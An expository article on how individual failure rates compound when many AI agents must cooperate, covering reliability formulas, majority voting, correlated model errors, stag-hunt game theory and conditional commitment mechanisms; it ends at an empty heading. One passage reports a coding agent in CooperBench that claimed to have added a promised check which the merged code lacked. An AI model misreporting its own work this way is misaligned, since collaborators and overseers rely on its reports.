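# How individual unreliability compounds when many AI agents must cooperate

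## How small failure rates add up in a group

When a joint result depends on every agent doing its part, a failure rate that hardly matters in one agent can make success unlikely for the group. An agent here is any party that acts on its own, whether a person, a firm or a program built on a large language model. Engineers have studied this effect in machines since the Second World War, and game theorists have studied a related one among players who must decide whether to rely on each other. AI developers now face both effects because they increasingly divide work among teams of AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that errors acceptable in isolation could compound in networks of such agents.

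The number of agents in the group is N, and the failure rate, ε, is the chance that one agent fails to do its part on one occasion. An agent cooperates when it makes a sacrifice to do its part in the joint effort, and defects when it does not do its part.

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move spoils it. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) assigned each move to a separate language-model agent, which received the position of the disks from the previous agent and passed on the new one. An error rate of 1% per move would look excellent on an ordinary benchmark, but Meyerson and colleagues would expect a chain of agents with that rate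 to fail after about 100 moves. They completed all the moves without an error by having several agents vote on each one.

### Games of cooperation

The Hanoi agents had no competing interests. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for failures among agents that share a goal, and "conflict" for failures to cooperate among agents whose goals differ. The prisoner's dilemma is a standard game theory model of conflict between two players. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own.

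The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Four players each start with 10 tokens and secretly decide how many to put into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 20 tokens, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. But players get back only half a token for each token they put in. If one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, the free rider ends with 25 tokens and the others with 15 each.

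Repeating the game changes the calculation because players can respond to what the others did before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the researchers who devised the game in 1950 had two colleagues play it one hundred times. In a repeated game, a player multiplies the next round's payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. Suppose both players in the example above cooperate until someone defects and then always defect. Defecting once gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Cooperation is then an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2. This assumes that players never defect by accident and always see correctly what the others did.

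### Kinds of unreliability

Real agents make mistakes both in acting and in observing each other, and they fail in other ways too. A *tremble* is an accidental wrong action, such as misplacing a disk in the Hanoi puzzle. An agent that trembled in one round will probably act correctly in the next. (Game theorists also use imagined trembles to test how fragile an equilibrium is, as in trembling-hand perfection.) A *misperception* is a wrong observation of what another agent did. It doesn't affect the joint result at first, but the mistaken agent may punish a failure that never happened or build on work that doesn't exist.

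One event can involve both. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) had coding agents write separate features of the same program and then merge their code. One agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported that it had, but the merged program lacked the check. Its partner, working in a separate copy of the code, could not verify the claim and relied on it.

A *permanent defector* never cooperates, so waiting for the next round does not help. A *Byzantine agent* may behave arbitrarily, including against the group. For example, it may send different reports to different members, or cooperate until defecting would do the most damage. Groups that must withstand Byzantine agents have to plan for the worst case, because an average failure rate is little help in predicting an opponent. *Correlated failures* tend to affect several agents at once, for example because the agents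 run on the same model. Trembles, misperceptions and a disposition to defect can all be correlated.

### When every agent must succeed

Suppose that cooperation follows a unanimity rule, so that it succeeds only if every agent does its part, and that the agents fail independently of one another. One agent does its part with probability 1−ε. Two agents both do so with probability (1−ε) × (1−ε), and each further agent adds another factor:

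P(all N succeed) = (1−ε)^N

| Failure rate ε | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59.9% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

At a failure rate of 1%, ten agents all succeed about 90% of the time, a hundred agents about 37% of the time, and a thousand agents almost never. For small ε, the probability that all N agents succeed is close to e^(−Nε), so it depends mostly on Nε, the expected number of failures. This is why the diagonals of the table are nearly constant.

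For a group of N agents to succeed with probability S, each agent's failure rate ε can be at most 1 − S^(1/N), or roughly −ln(S)/N. For 90% success, the limit is about 0.105/N, which is about 1% for ten agents, 0.1% for a hundred, and 0.01% for a thousand. Without votes or checks, agents solving the million-move puzzle would need an error rate of about one in ten million.

A reliability handbook from NAVSEA, the US Navy's ship-systems command, traces the formula to the German V-1 missile programme and gives its informal name as Lusser's law, after the engineer Robert Lusser. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, calls it the series model, by analogy with an electric circuit that stops carrying current when any one component breaks. The model assumes that components fail independently and that the system fails as soon as one component does.

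Agent teams do not always meet the first condition, or keep ε constant as the group grows. In an experiment on 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues raised the number of coding agents from two to four and required the merged code to pass the tests for every agent's feature. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The two-agent result implies a failure rate of about 17% per agent. If that rate had stayed constant, the formula would have predicted 57% success with three agents and 47% with four. The observed results instead imply failure rates of 23% per agent with three agents and 26% with four. Each added agent seems to have made the others' work harder as well as adding its own chance of failure, which is plausible when each must keep track of everyone else's changes. With so few tasks, the exact rates are uncertain.

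Errors can also pass from one agent to the next. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, and tested after each rewrite whether the model could still answer factual questions about the original. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers, a loss that compounds as in the product formula. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes such chains of error partly to agents' tendency to accept flawed inputs that a human colleague might have questioned.

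Dividing work among several agents can still be better than giving it all to one. An agent that carries out 100 steps alone has 100 chances to fail, and its error rate tends to rise as its context grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, compare this loss of accuracy with the information lost when one agent hands over to another. They tested the trade-off on ledger reconciliation. From separate measurements of the two losses, they predicted that dividing the work would start to give better results at about 10 transactions. The divided system did better at all three lengths they ran (20, 50 and 100 transactions). The number of steps that must all succeed matters in either arrangement, and dividing them helps when it lowers ε by more than the handoffs raise it.

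### When the group can spare some agents

Under a threshold rule, it is enough that m of the N agents do their part, so the group can absorb N−m failures. The chance that exactly j agents fail follows from the binomial distribution. There are C(N, j) ways to choose which j agents fail, and each such pattern has probability ε^j × (1−ε)^(N−j). Adding up the tolerable cases gives

P(at least m succeed) = Σ C(N, j) × ε^j × (1−ε)^(N−j), summed over j = 0, 1, …, N−m

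With m = N only the first term remains, and the formula becomes the unanimity formula again.

In a group of 100 agents with a failure rate ε of 1%, tolerating one failure raises the group's chance of success from 36.6% to 73.6%. Tolerating two raises it to 92.1%, and tolerating five raises it to 99.95%, because such a group averages one failure and very rarely has six or more. Tolerating five failures helps much less when more failures are likely. If ε is 5%, the group of 100 succeeds only 62% of the time. If ε stays at 1% but the group grows to 1,000, it succeeds only 7% of the time, because it now averages ten failures. A group of 1,000 that can tolerate 50 failures, the same 5% share as before, almost never fails. When agents fail independently and the tolerated share exceeds ε, growth makes the group more reliable, whereas it makes a group that requires unanimity less reliable.

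Spare agents help only if they can stand in for the ones that fail. A missing contribution to a common pot may not matter, but no later agent in the Hanoi chain can make up for a wrong move. Meyerson and colleagues therefore built the redundancy into each move. They asked agents for the same move again and again until one answer led every other by a set number of votes, d. If there is a single competing wrong answer, it wins the vote with probability

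ε^d / (ε^d + (1−ε)^d)

With an error rate of one in a thousand and a required lead of three votes, the chance that a wrong move wins the vote is about one in a billion. The chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is then 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move. Voting is much easier than making every agent a million times more reliable, although it multiplies the number of calls to the model. How well it works also depends on the task. The Hanoi agents received the correct strategy in their instructions, and the system could compare their short answers for exact agreement.

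The vote itself can also fail. If the mechanism that combines the answers fails with probability v, and the probability that too many agents fail is F, the whole system fails with probability v + (1−v)F. Adding agents cannot bring that below v. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting with three models that read official web pages about chemicals and extracted the hazard statements. On substances with several hazards, the best model made no errors in 70 runs, the second made 7 in 69 and the weakest made 30 in 70. A majority vote of the three erred once in 70. Voting protected the user from the weakest model but gave no advantage over using the best one alone. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate that a voting mechanism that failed 5% of the time would erase most of the benefit over the second-best model. Their test used only nine substances,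 so the comparison between the vote and the best model remains uncertain.

### When agents fail together

The threshold calculation depends heavily on agents failing independently. If they always fail together instead, the group behaves like one agent, and its chance of success is 1−ε regardless of its size or the rule. That chance is much higher than with independent failures under unanimity, but lower for a group that relies on spare agents, because the spares fail along with the rest.

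Anchan and Sen use a simple model for the cases in between. With probability ρ, a single draw decides the outcome for all agents at once, and otherwise each agent succeeds or fails independently. The correlation between any two agents is then exactly ρ. Applied to 100 agents with a 1% failure rate, the model gives these chances of success:

| Correlation ρ | All 100 must succeed | 95 of 100 must succeed |
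|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.6% | 99.95% |
| 0.1 | 42.8% | 99.85% |
| 0.5 | 67.8% | 99.47% |
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% |

In the right-hand column, the chance of failure grows almost twentyfold, from 0.05% to 1%. Anchan and Sen prove that a majority vote's failure probability in this model never falls below ρ × ε, however many agents take part. They also caution that a measured correlation does not determine this minimum exactly. With a failure rate of 5.5% and a correlation of 0.12, the minimum is 0.7% if the shared failures follow their simple model, but it could be as high as 3.1% under other patterns with the same correlation.

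Measured correlations among language models are often much higher than 0.12. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets (2026)* reports an average error correlation of 0.68 between separate agents running on the same model, and 0.40 between agents on different models. The standard formula N/(1+(N−1)ρ) gives the number of independent forecasters equivalent to N forecasters with correlation ρ. Ten agents on different models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Ten on the same model are equivalent to about 1.4, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 1.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* found still higher correlations, 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasts of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions. Forecasting probably overstates the problem, because when an event surprises everyone, all forecasters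 are wrong in the same direction even if they reasoned differently.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines how often models choose the same wrong answer. When two of 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard both erred, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Errors coincided more often between models from the same company. They also coincided more often between more accurate models, even across companies and architectures. Better models therefore lower ε, but the failures that remain are harder to catch with a second model.

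Choosing models that differ from one another helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared the writing of 38 models using a data-compression method that detects shared patterns in how texts are put together. Groups of five models that differed most on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups. They did not test agents acting together, and a correlation on exam questions may not carry over to joint work. Correlated errors did matter in the Hanoi system. Some moves drew repeated errors far more often than chance would explain, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Meyerson and colleagues reduced the problem by discarding overlong or badly formatted answers, which were often signs of confused reasoning.

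### Mechanical and strategic compounding

All the calculations above assume that agents keep trying to cooperate but fail at rate ε. This is mechanical compounding, in which the failures themselves add up. In strategic compounding, agents that could have cooperated stop doing so because they expect others to fail or have seen them fail.

A project can fail just because agents expect that others might fail. Suppose each participant must put in 1 unit and the project returns 2 units to each, but only if all N do their part. An agent that is sure of its own contribution can expect to gain from making it only if the probability that all the others succeed is above 1/2. At a failure rate of 1% per agent, that holds for groups of up to 69. In a group of 70, each agent therefore has reason to stay out, even if all of them are willing and 99% reliable. If they stay out, the project never succeeds,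 whereas it would succeed 49% of the time if they all tried.

Observed failures can have the same effect in a repeated game. If agents cooperate until anyone fails and then defect forever, a failure rate of 1% produces the first failure after about 50 rounds on average in a pair, but after 1.6 rounds in a group of 100. The failure alone would have spoiled only one round, but the agents' reaction spoils every round after it. People in public goods experiments react less abruptly, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Economic Games* describes a similar pattern in many of them, where people cooperate at first and mostly free ride after several rounds. When participants could pay to punish individual free riders, cooperation became stable, although the punishments used up much of the gain.

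Allowing for some failures reduces mechanical compounding but can make strategic compounding worse. Suppose the project with a cost of 1 and a payoff of 2 now needs only 95 of 100 agents to succeed, and pays everyone, including those who did nothing. If all the agents try, the project succeeds 99.95% of the time. But one agent's contribution decides the outcome only when exactly five of the other 99 fail, which happens about 0.3% of the time, so a self-interested agent would keep its 1 and leave the work to the others.

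## One-shot joint action when players make mistakes

In game theory, a project that succeeds only if everyone takes part is called a stag hunt. The name comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who could catch a stag only if each kept to his post, although any of them might leave to chase a passing hare. In the N-player version, each player decides once whether to join, without seeing the others' choices. Joining costs c. If all N join, each receives b, which is more than c. If anyone stays out, those who joined receive nothing and still bear the cost. A player that stays out gets 0.

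A player does best by joining if everyone else joins, and by staying out if anyone else stays out, so everyone joining and everyone staying out are both Nash equilibria. Unlike a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, a player here cannot gain by exploiting the others. Mistakes create two separate problems. The others may be too likely to fail for joining to be worthwhile, and even when all the players would gain from joining, they may not trust one another enough to do it.

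### The break-even group size

Suppose that all N players mean to join, but each one trembles with probability ε and drops out. A player that joins pays c for certain and receives b only if the other N−1 players all join too. Joining is worthwhile if

b(1−ε)^(N−1) ≥ c

The player's own failure rate does not appear, because a player that drops out by accident pays nothing. If it had to pay even for a failed attempt, the exponent would be N instead of N−1. Solving for N gives the largest group in which joining is worthwhile:

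N ≤ 1 + ln(b/c) / (−ln(1−ε))

The earlier example, with b = 2c and ε = 1%, had a limit of 69 players. Other rewards and failure rates give these limits:

| Failure rate ε | b = 2c | b = 10c | b = 100c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Making agents more reliable raises the limit more than increasing the reward does. Multiplying the reward by fifty raises the limit less than sevenfold, while cutting the failure rate to a tenth raises it about tenfold.

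Beyond the limit, staying out is each player's best choice whatever the others intend, because trembles cap the chance that they all join, so more trust would not help. If all 100 members of a group tried to join at b = 2c and ε = 1%, each one that succeeded would lose about 0.26c on average. The group needs more reliable members, a rule that tolerates absences, or some protection against joining an action that then fails, such as an agreement that binds nobody until enough parties have signed.

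Correlated trembles raise the limit on group size. In Anchan and Sen's model, a single draw decides everyone's outcome with probability ρ, so if one player manages to join, the probability that all the others do too is ρ + (1−ρ)(1−ε)^(N−1). With b = 2c and ε = 1%, increasing ρ from 0 to 0.4 raises the limit from 69 to 179 players. With the same values of b and ε, joining is worthwhile in a group of any size if ρ is 0.5 or more.

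### Trembling-hand perfection

Large groups fare much better under the best-known test of whether an equilibrium withstands mistakes. Selten (1975) introduced this test, now called trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*. He wanted to exclude equilibria that depend on players acting irrationally in situations they never expect to reach.

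In a simple game, a firm decides whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 3. If it enters, the incumbent can start a price war, which leaves both with 0, or share the market, which gives the entrant 3 and the incumbent 1. In one Nash equilibrium, the firm stays out because the incumbent plans to start a price war if it enters. The plan doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff as long as the firm stays out, but carrying it out would be irrational.

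Van Damme (2002), in *Strategic equilibrium*, sets out Selten's procedure for excluding such cases. It replaces the original game with a perturbed game, in which each player has a small probability of making a mistake at every decision, and a mistake can lead to any available action. In an equilibrium of the perturbed game, each player's intentions are best given everyone's mistakes. An equilibrium of the original game is trembling-hand perfect if equilibria of the perturbed games converge on it as the probability of mistakes goes to zero, for at least one sequence of such games. In the market example, the firm sometimes enters by accident in every perturbed game, so the incumbent must plan to share the market. The equilibrium with the price war is therefore not trembling-hand perfect.

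Universal joining in the stag hunt is trembling-hand perfect, however large the group. In a group of a million with b = 2c, joining is worthwhile if ε is below about seven in ten million. Any sequence of trembles that shrinks to zero eventually stays below that level. From then on, universal joining is an equilibrium of each perturbed game, so it is also the limit. The same argument works for every finite N. But with the same payoffs and a fixed failure rate of 1%, universal joining stops being an equilibrium once the group reaches 70.

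The two results are compatible because they take limits in a different order:

- For any fixed N, (1−ε)^(N−1) approaches 1 as ε goes to 0.
- For any fixed ε above 0, (1−ε)^(N−1) approaches 0 as N grows.

*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) makes this point with a model closer to Rousseau's story, in which each hunter independently has a probability ε of meeting a hare and leaving. Whether joining is worthwhile in an actual group depends roughly on the product of the group's size, N, and its failure rate, ε. With b = 2c, joining is worthwhile if Nε is below about 0.69. Trembling-hand perfection establishes only that joining is worthwhile at some low enough failure rate, which could be lower than any real agent achieves.

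Trembling-hand perfection also doesn't help predict what players will do, because everyone staying out is trembling-hand perfect too. Stricter definitions do not separate the two equilibria either. Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium, for example, requires a player's mistakes to be much rarer when they reduce that player's payoff more. Both equilibria of the stag hunt satisfy it, because a player that deviates alone from either one is strictly worse off.

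### Risk dominance

In a group of 30 with b = 2c and ε = 1%, everyone would gain on average if all tried to join. But a player that expects the others to stay out will stay out too. One argument for expecting everyone to join is that the players all prefer that outcome and know they could talk each other into it, so they should reach the same conclusion without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming the group reasons as a single agent.

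Talking may not help much anyway. Van Damme gives a two-player version of the game in which both players get 4 if both take the risky action, but a player that takes it alone gets 0. A player that takes the safe action gets 3 if the other takes the risky one, and 2 if the other also plays safe. Each player gains if the other takes the risk, whatever it plans to do itself, so its promise to take the risk reveals nothing about its plans. This argument, due to Robert Aumann, is weaker in the basic stag hunt, where a player that stays out has nothing to gain from misleading the others.

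John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance to compare equilibria without assuming such trust. In a symmetric two-player game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where a player loses more by being the only one to deviate. In the two-player stag hunt, a lone deviator loses b−c if both were joining and c if both were staying out. Joining is therefore risk-dominant if b is more than 2c, which is also when joining is the better choice for a player that thinks the other is equally likely to join or stay out. In van Damme's example, a lone deviator loses 1 from the risky outcome and 2 from the safe one, so playing safe is risk-dominant, even though each player would get 4 from the risky outcome and only 2 from the safe one.

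For larger groups, Harsanyi and Selten begin with players who do not know which equilibrium to expect. Each player thinks the others will either all join or all stay out, and joins if it considers the first possibility more likely than c/b. An outside observer who regards every such belief as equally likely will expect each player to join with probability 1−c/b, independently of the others. Universal joining is then risk-dominant if joining is the best response to that expectation, which requires

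(1−c/b)^(N−1) > c/b

This again means b must exceed 2c for two players, but it must exceed about 5.7c for ten and about 30c for a hundred. The requirement grows without limit as players are added because each additional player might not take part.

### Global games

Harsanyi and Selten assume what players initially believe about one another. A global game derives those beliefs from small differences in what the players know. Each player privately observes the payoffs with a slight error, so no player can be sure what the others have seen. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Van Damme and Carlsson (1993) proved that in games with two players and two actions, players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as these errors vanish. Players therefore join when joining is risk-dominant, but the risk-dominant equilibrium can be worse for both of them than the other one.

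Their stag hunt paper extends the method to N players. Suppose that ten players would each receive 10 if all joined, and that each has a private, slightly inaccurate estimate of the cost of joining. Before getting their estimates, they consider a wide range of costs equally likely, including some above 10 and some below 0. A player with an estimate above 10 stays out whatever it expects the others to do. A player with an estimate just below 10 also stays out, because it thinks at least one of the others probably has an estimate above 10. Players with slightly lower estimates can anticipate this and stay out too, and the same reasoning then applies to players with still lower estimates.

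To see where it stops, consider a player that expects the others to join only if their estimates are lower than its own. Its own estimate is equally likely to be the lowest, the second lowest and so on, up to the highest. The chance that all nine others have lower estimates is therefore 1/10, and joining is worth 10 × 1/10 = 1 on average. The player should join only if it estimates the cost at less than 1. A matching argument starts from costs below 0, where everyone joins, and spreads upward to the same point. In general, players join if

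c < b/N

The size of the errors does not affect the result. Ten players may all know that the cost is almost exactly 2 and that each would gain 8 if everyone joined, yet still stay out, because none of them can rule out a chain of doubts about what the others think.

The table compares the smallest reward, as a multiple of the cost, that each approach requires. The first column gives the reward at which everyone joining can be an equilibrium despite trembles. The other two give the reward at which players choose to join if they never tremble.

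| Group size N | Fixed 1% trembles | Risk dominance | Global game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 30 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 191 | 1,000 |

In small groups, doubts about whether others will join are a bigger obstacle than trembles. With b = 2c, a group of three stays out in the global game, while 1% trembles alone would leave joining worthwhile for up to 69 players. But the reward needed to offset these trembles grows exponentially with group size, and exceeds the reward needed in the global game at about 650 players.

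### Mistakes that depend on their cost

The break-even formula gives every player the same failure rate, no matter how much a mistake would reduce their payoff. In 1995, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed a different approach, called quantal response equilibrium. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) explains that a random error changes how attractive each action looks, and the player takes the one that looks best. Mistakes that would reduce the payoff more are rarer, because only a large error can hide a large difference in payoffs. In equilibrium, the players correctly anticipate how often the others will choose each action.

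The usual version is the logit model. If every player joins with probability p, it requires

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(b × p^(N−1) − c)))

The expression in the inner brackets is the average gain from joining. The parameter λ describes how sensitive players are to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose at random, and when λ is large they almost always take the better action.

In a large group this makes cooperation more fragile. Take c = 1, b = 2 and λ = 5. In a pair, there is an equilibrium in which each player fails to join only 0.7% of the time. In a group of six, the failure rate rises to 1.2%. In a group of seven, this equilibrium no longer exists, and in the only one left, each player joins just 0.7% of the time. A fixed failure rate of 0.7% would have allowed groups of almost 100. The limit is lower here because each added player makes success less likely, so players lose less by staying out and make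 that mistake more often. These extra mistakes reduce the value of joining further.

Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, applied the logit model to a game in which players choose how much effort to make. Each player receives the lowest effort in the group, minus a cost c for each unit of its own effort. If c is between 0 and 1, any effort level shared by all players is a Nash equilibrium, regardless of group size. With logit noise there is only one equilibrium, in which effort falls as the cost or the number of players rises. This agrees with experiments on people.

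Goeree and Holt (2005) explain in *An experimental study of costly coordination* that, as the noise disappears, players' choices approach the equilibrium that maximises a function called the game's potential, which here is the lowest effort minus the total cost of everyone's effort. If all N players choose effort e, the potential is e(1−Nc). It is highest at maximum effort when c is below 1/N, and at minimum effort when c is above 1/N. With a cost of 0.25 per unit, three players would choose the maximum and five the minimum. The global game with b = 1 has the same cut-off, although its players observe the payoffs imprecisely, whereas here they misjudge which action is better.

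### How much depends on the form of the noise

That agreement does not extend to every kind of noise. Van Damme and Carlsson show that different kinds of slight uncertainty about payoffs can lead to opposite conclusions in the same stag hunt. If 50 hunters with b = 2c each make an imprecise estimate of the same number of hares, they do not hunt the stag. If each instead has an independent 1% chance of meeting a hare, any hunter's 49 partners all stay at their posts 61% of the time, so hunting the stag remains an equilibrium.

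Haile and colleagues raise a more general objection to quantal response equilibrium. They prove that if the noise can take any form, the model can reproduce any pattern of behaviour in which every action has some chance of being chosen. Suppose that joining is worth 1 more than staying out, but players join only 30% of the time. An error that adds 3.5 to the apparent value of joining 30% of the time, and subtracts 1.5 the other 70%, reproduces this exactly. The error averages zero, but it makes staying out look better 70% of the time. A good fit to behaviour in one game is therefore weak evidence for the model unless the researcher had a reason beforehand to choose that form of noise.

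Researchers can answer this objection by restricting the noise before they look at the results. Haile and colleagues point out that the logit model excludes many patterns of behaviour, and that researchers can test a model further by limiting how the noise may vary between related games. Goeree and Holt, for example, estimated the amount of noise from two-person games and used it to predict behaviour in three-person games.

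Morris and Yang's *Coordination and Continuous Stochastic Choice* offers a more basic defence of the noise in global games. Its players pay a small cost for information about whether an investment is worthwhile. If no player can perfectly distinguish almost identical situations, a single equilibrium remains as information becomes cheap. In that equilibrium, players act as if every possible share of the others were equally likely to invest, the same belief that produced the 1/N in the stag hunt. The result therefore depends more on a plausible limit to what players can perceive than on the exact distribution of their errors.

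Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the choice between independent and correlated noise depends on the situation. If agents agree on a project's value but sometimes independently crash or forget their part, the break-even formula is the natural starting point. If each agent must judge from its own evidence whether the project is worth joining, the global game is a better model, and even very reliable agents may need a reward that grows in proportion to the group's size.

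## Conditional commitments among many parties

Players who would all gain from a joint project may still stay out because they doubt one another. A conditional commitment, which is a binding promise to cooperate if and only if certain others do, removes much of this doubt. A player can make one without guessing what the others will do. Some US states have made such promises in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each member pledges its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but the pledge takes effect only once the members together hold a majority of electoral votes.

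Inspired by the compact, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023), in *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, propose a more general mechanism for climate policy. Each country i submits a function f_i that gives the least it will do for every combination of the others' actions. The function may not decrease when the others do more. The mechanism then finds the largest combination of actions in which every country's action a_i satisfies

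a_i ≤ f_i(the others' actions)

and binds each country to do at least its part. To find this combination, one can start by assuming that every country does the most it has offered, reduce the action of any country whose conditions the others do not meet, and repeat until nothing changes.

In one example, country A offers to cut 1 gigatonne of carbon for every 2 that the world cuts, up to 10 a year. Countries B, C and D each offer to cut 8 if the world cuts at least 30. Together they can cut 34, which meets everyone's conditions. But if D withdraws, the other three can offer at most 26, so B and C no longer have to cut. A then has nothing to match, and the total falls to 0. If B, C and D had required a world total of only 24, the agreement would have survived the withdrawal of any one country.

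The mechanism is attractive in theory. Jobst Heitzig proved earlier that, in a broad class of games, its most stable outcomes are those that no group of players could improve on by making a separate deal among themselves. Learning agents had trouble finding these outcomes. In a simple game with two identical regions, the total payoff was 1.442 without commitments and 1.496 at best, and Heitzig and colleagues' agents reached about 1.47. They suspect that the learning algorithm they had to use caused the shortfall. They also tried letting players rank their offers, so that the group could retreat from an agreement that demanded too much. With many players, one wrong ranking was enough to bind everyone to excessive contributions, so they replaced that rule with a form of voting.

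### Clauses that tolerate dropouts

Suppose ten parties each consider contributing 1 unit to a common pot, which an organiser doubles and divides equally among all ten. Each party independently has a 5% chance of dropping out before the mechanism evaluates the commitments, perhaps because its parliament rejects the bill.

Suppose each of ten parties independently has a 5% chance of dropping out. If each promises to contribute provided all nine others do, one dropout ends the agreement, so it holds 60% of the time. If each promises to contribute provided at least seven others do, the agreement survives two dropouts, because each of the eight remaining parties still has seven partners. A third dropout would leave each remaining party with six partners and release them all from their promises. By the binomial formula, at most two parties drop out 99% of the time, so the agreement holds that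 often.

Like other threshold rules, the looser clause also gives parties a reason to stay out deliberately. Each party gets back only 0.2 of the unit it contributes, and its signature decides the outcome only 6% of the time. If the other nine sign, the tenth therefore does better by refusing. Under the strict clause, it does better by signing because its refusal would end the agreement.

The mechanism can reduce this conflict by letting each party make several offers. Suppose each party promises 1 unit if all nine others contribute in full, half a unit if at least eight others contribute half, and a fifth of a unit if at least seven others contribute a fifth. If one or two parties drop out, the agreement shrinks instead of ending, but each party still loses by leaving.

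| Each party contributes if | Agreement holds | Average total, if all ten sign | Signing pays if the other nine sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nine others do | 60% | 6.0 of 10 | yes |
| at least seven others do | 99% | 9.4 of 10 | no |
| graduated offers | 99% | 7.5 of 10 | yes |

Heitzig and colleagues recommend smooth functions, so that everyone's obligations adjust automatically if, for example, one country enters a recession. Smoothness alone does not prevent a collapse. If each of the ten parties promises to match the average contribution of the others, one dropout pulls that average below what the remaining nine are contributing. They reduce their contributions, which lowers the average again, and contributions eventually fall to zero. If each party instead promises half a unit unconditionally plus half the others' average, the remaining nine settle at 0.9 units each. But that reduction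 is too small to deter a party from leaving this pot.

### Failing to perform after signing

These calculations assume that parties fail before the mechanism evaluates their commitments. A party that fails afterwards does more damage, because the others are already bound.

In the earlier stag hunt with 100 players, a reward of twice the cost c, and a failure rate ε of 1%, each player that joins without an agreement loses about 0.26c on average. If the players instead sign promises to join provided all the others do, and any failures happen at the signing stage, they join only when everyone has signed. Each player then gains about 0.37c on average. Players lose nothing in a failed attempt, and if failures are independent from one attempt to the next, the group needs fewer than three attempts on average. But if everyone signs and the 1% failures happen during the hunt itself, the average loss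 of 0.26c returns, and so does the limit on group size.

Heitzig and colleagues assumed full compliance in their simulations. For real agreements, they suggest enforcement through national courts, with monitoring and sanctions where the courts are too weak. They did not address parties that irrationally refuse an offer that would benefit them. Making each obligation depend on what others have done, rather than what they have signed, would limit the damage from parties that don't perform, but it would require one party to act before the others.

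### Chains of thresholds

People often follow similar conditions without any formal agreement, for example by joining a strike once enough others have. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

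If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one participant instead of 100. The two crowds are almost identical, so Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer people's attitudes from what a crowd does.

Heitzig's mechanism would bind all 100 people in either crowd. It works down from full participation, where each person has 99 others taking part, so every threshold is met. Granovetter's process builds up from zero, so a gap in the thresholds stops it.

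But working down does not protect the group from a dropout. If the person with threshold 1 leaves the original crowd and nobody takes their place, the person with threshold 99 has only 98 others and leaves too. The person with threshold 98 then has only 97 others, and so on until one participant remains. Reducing the highest threshold from 99 to 98 would have prevented this, because everyone could then have tolerated losing any one person. By contrast, a process that builds up from zero needs some slack at every step.

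A little randomness can provide that slack. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let people sometimes join too early or fail to join, mostly when the number of participants was close to their threshold. In one version, with an average error rate of 3%, each person with threshold 2 had a 45% chance of joining after the first window broke. The outcome became much less sensitive to a single missing threshold. Random joining could also start a movement in a group with too few instigators, especially if the group was large. Dropouts cannot help in this way because they only remove participants, whereas the errors in this model also add them.

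### Programs that read one another

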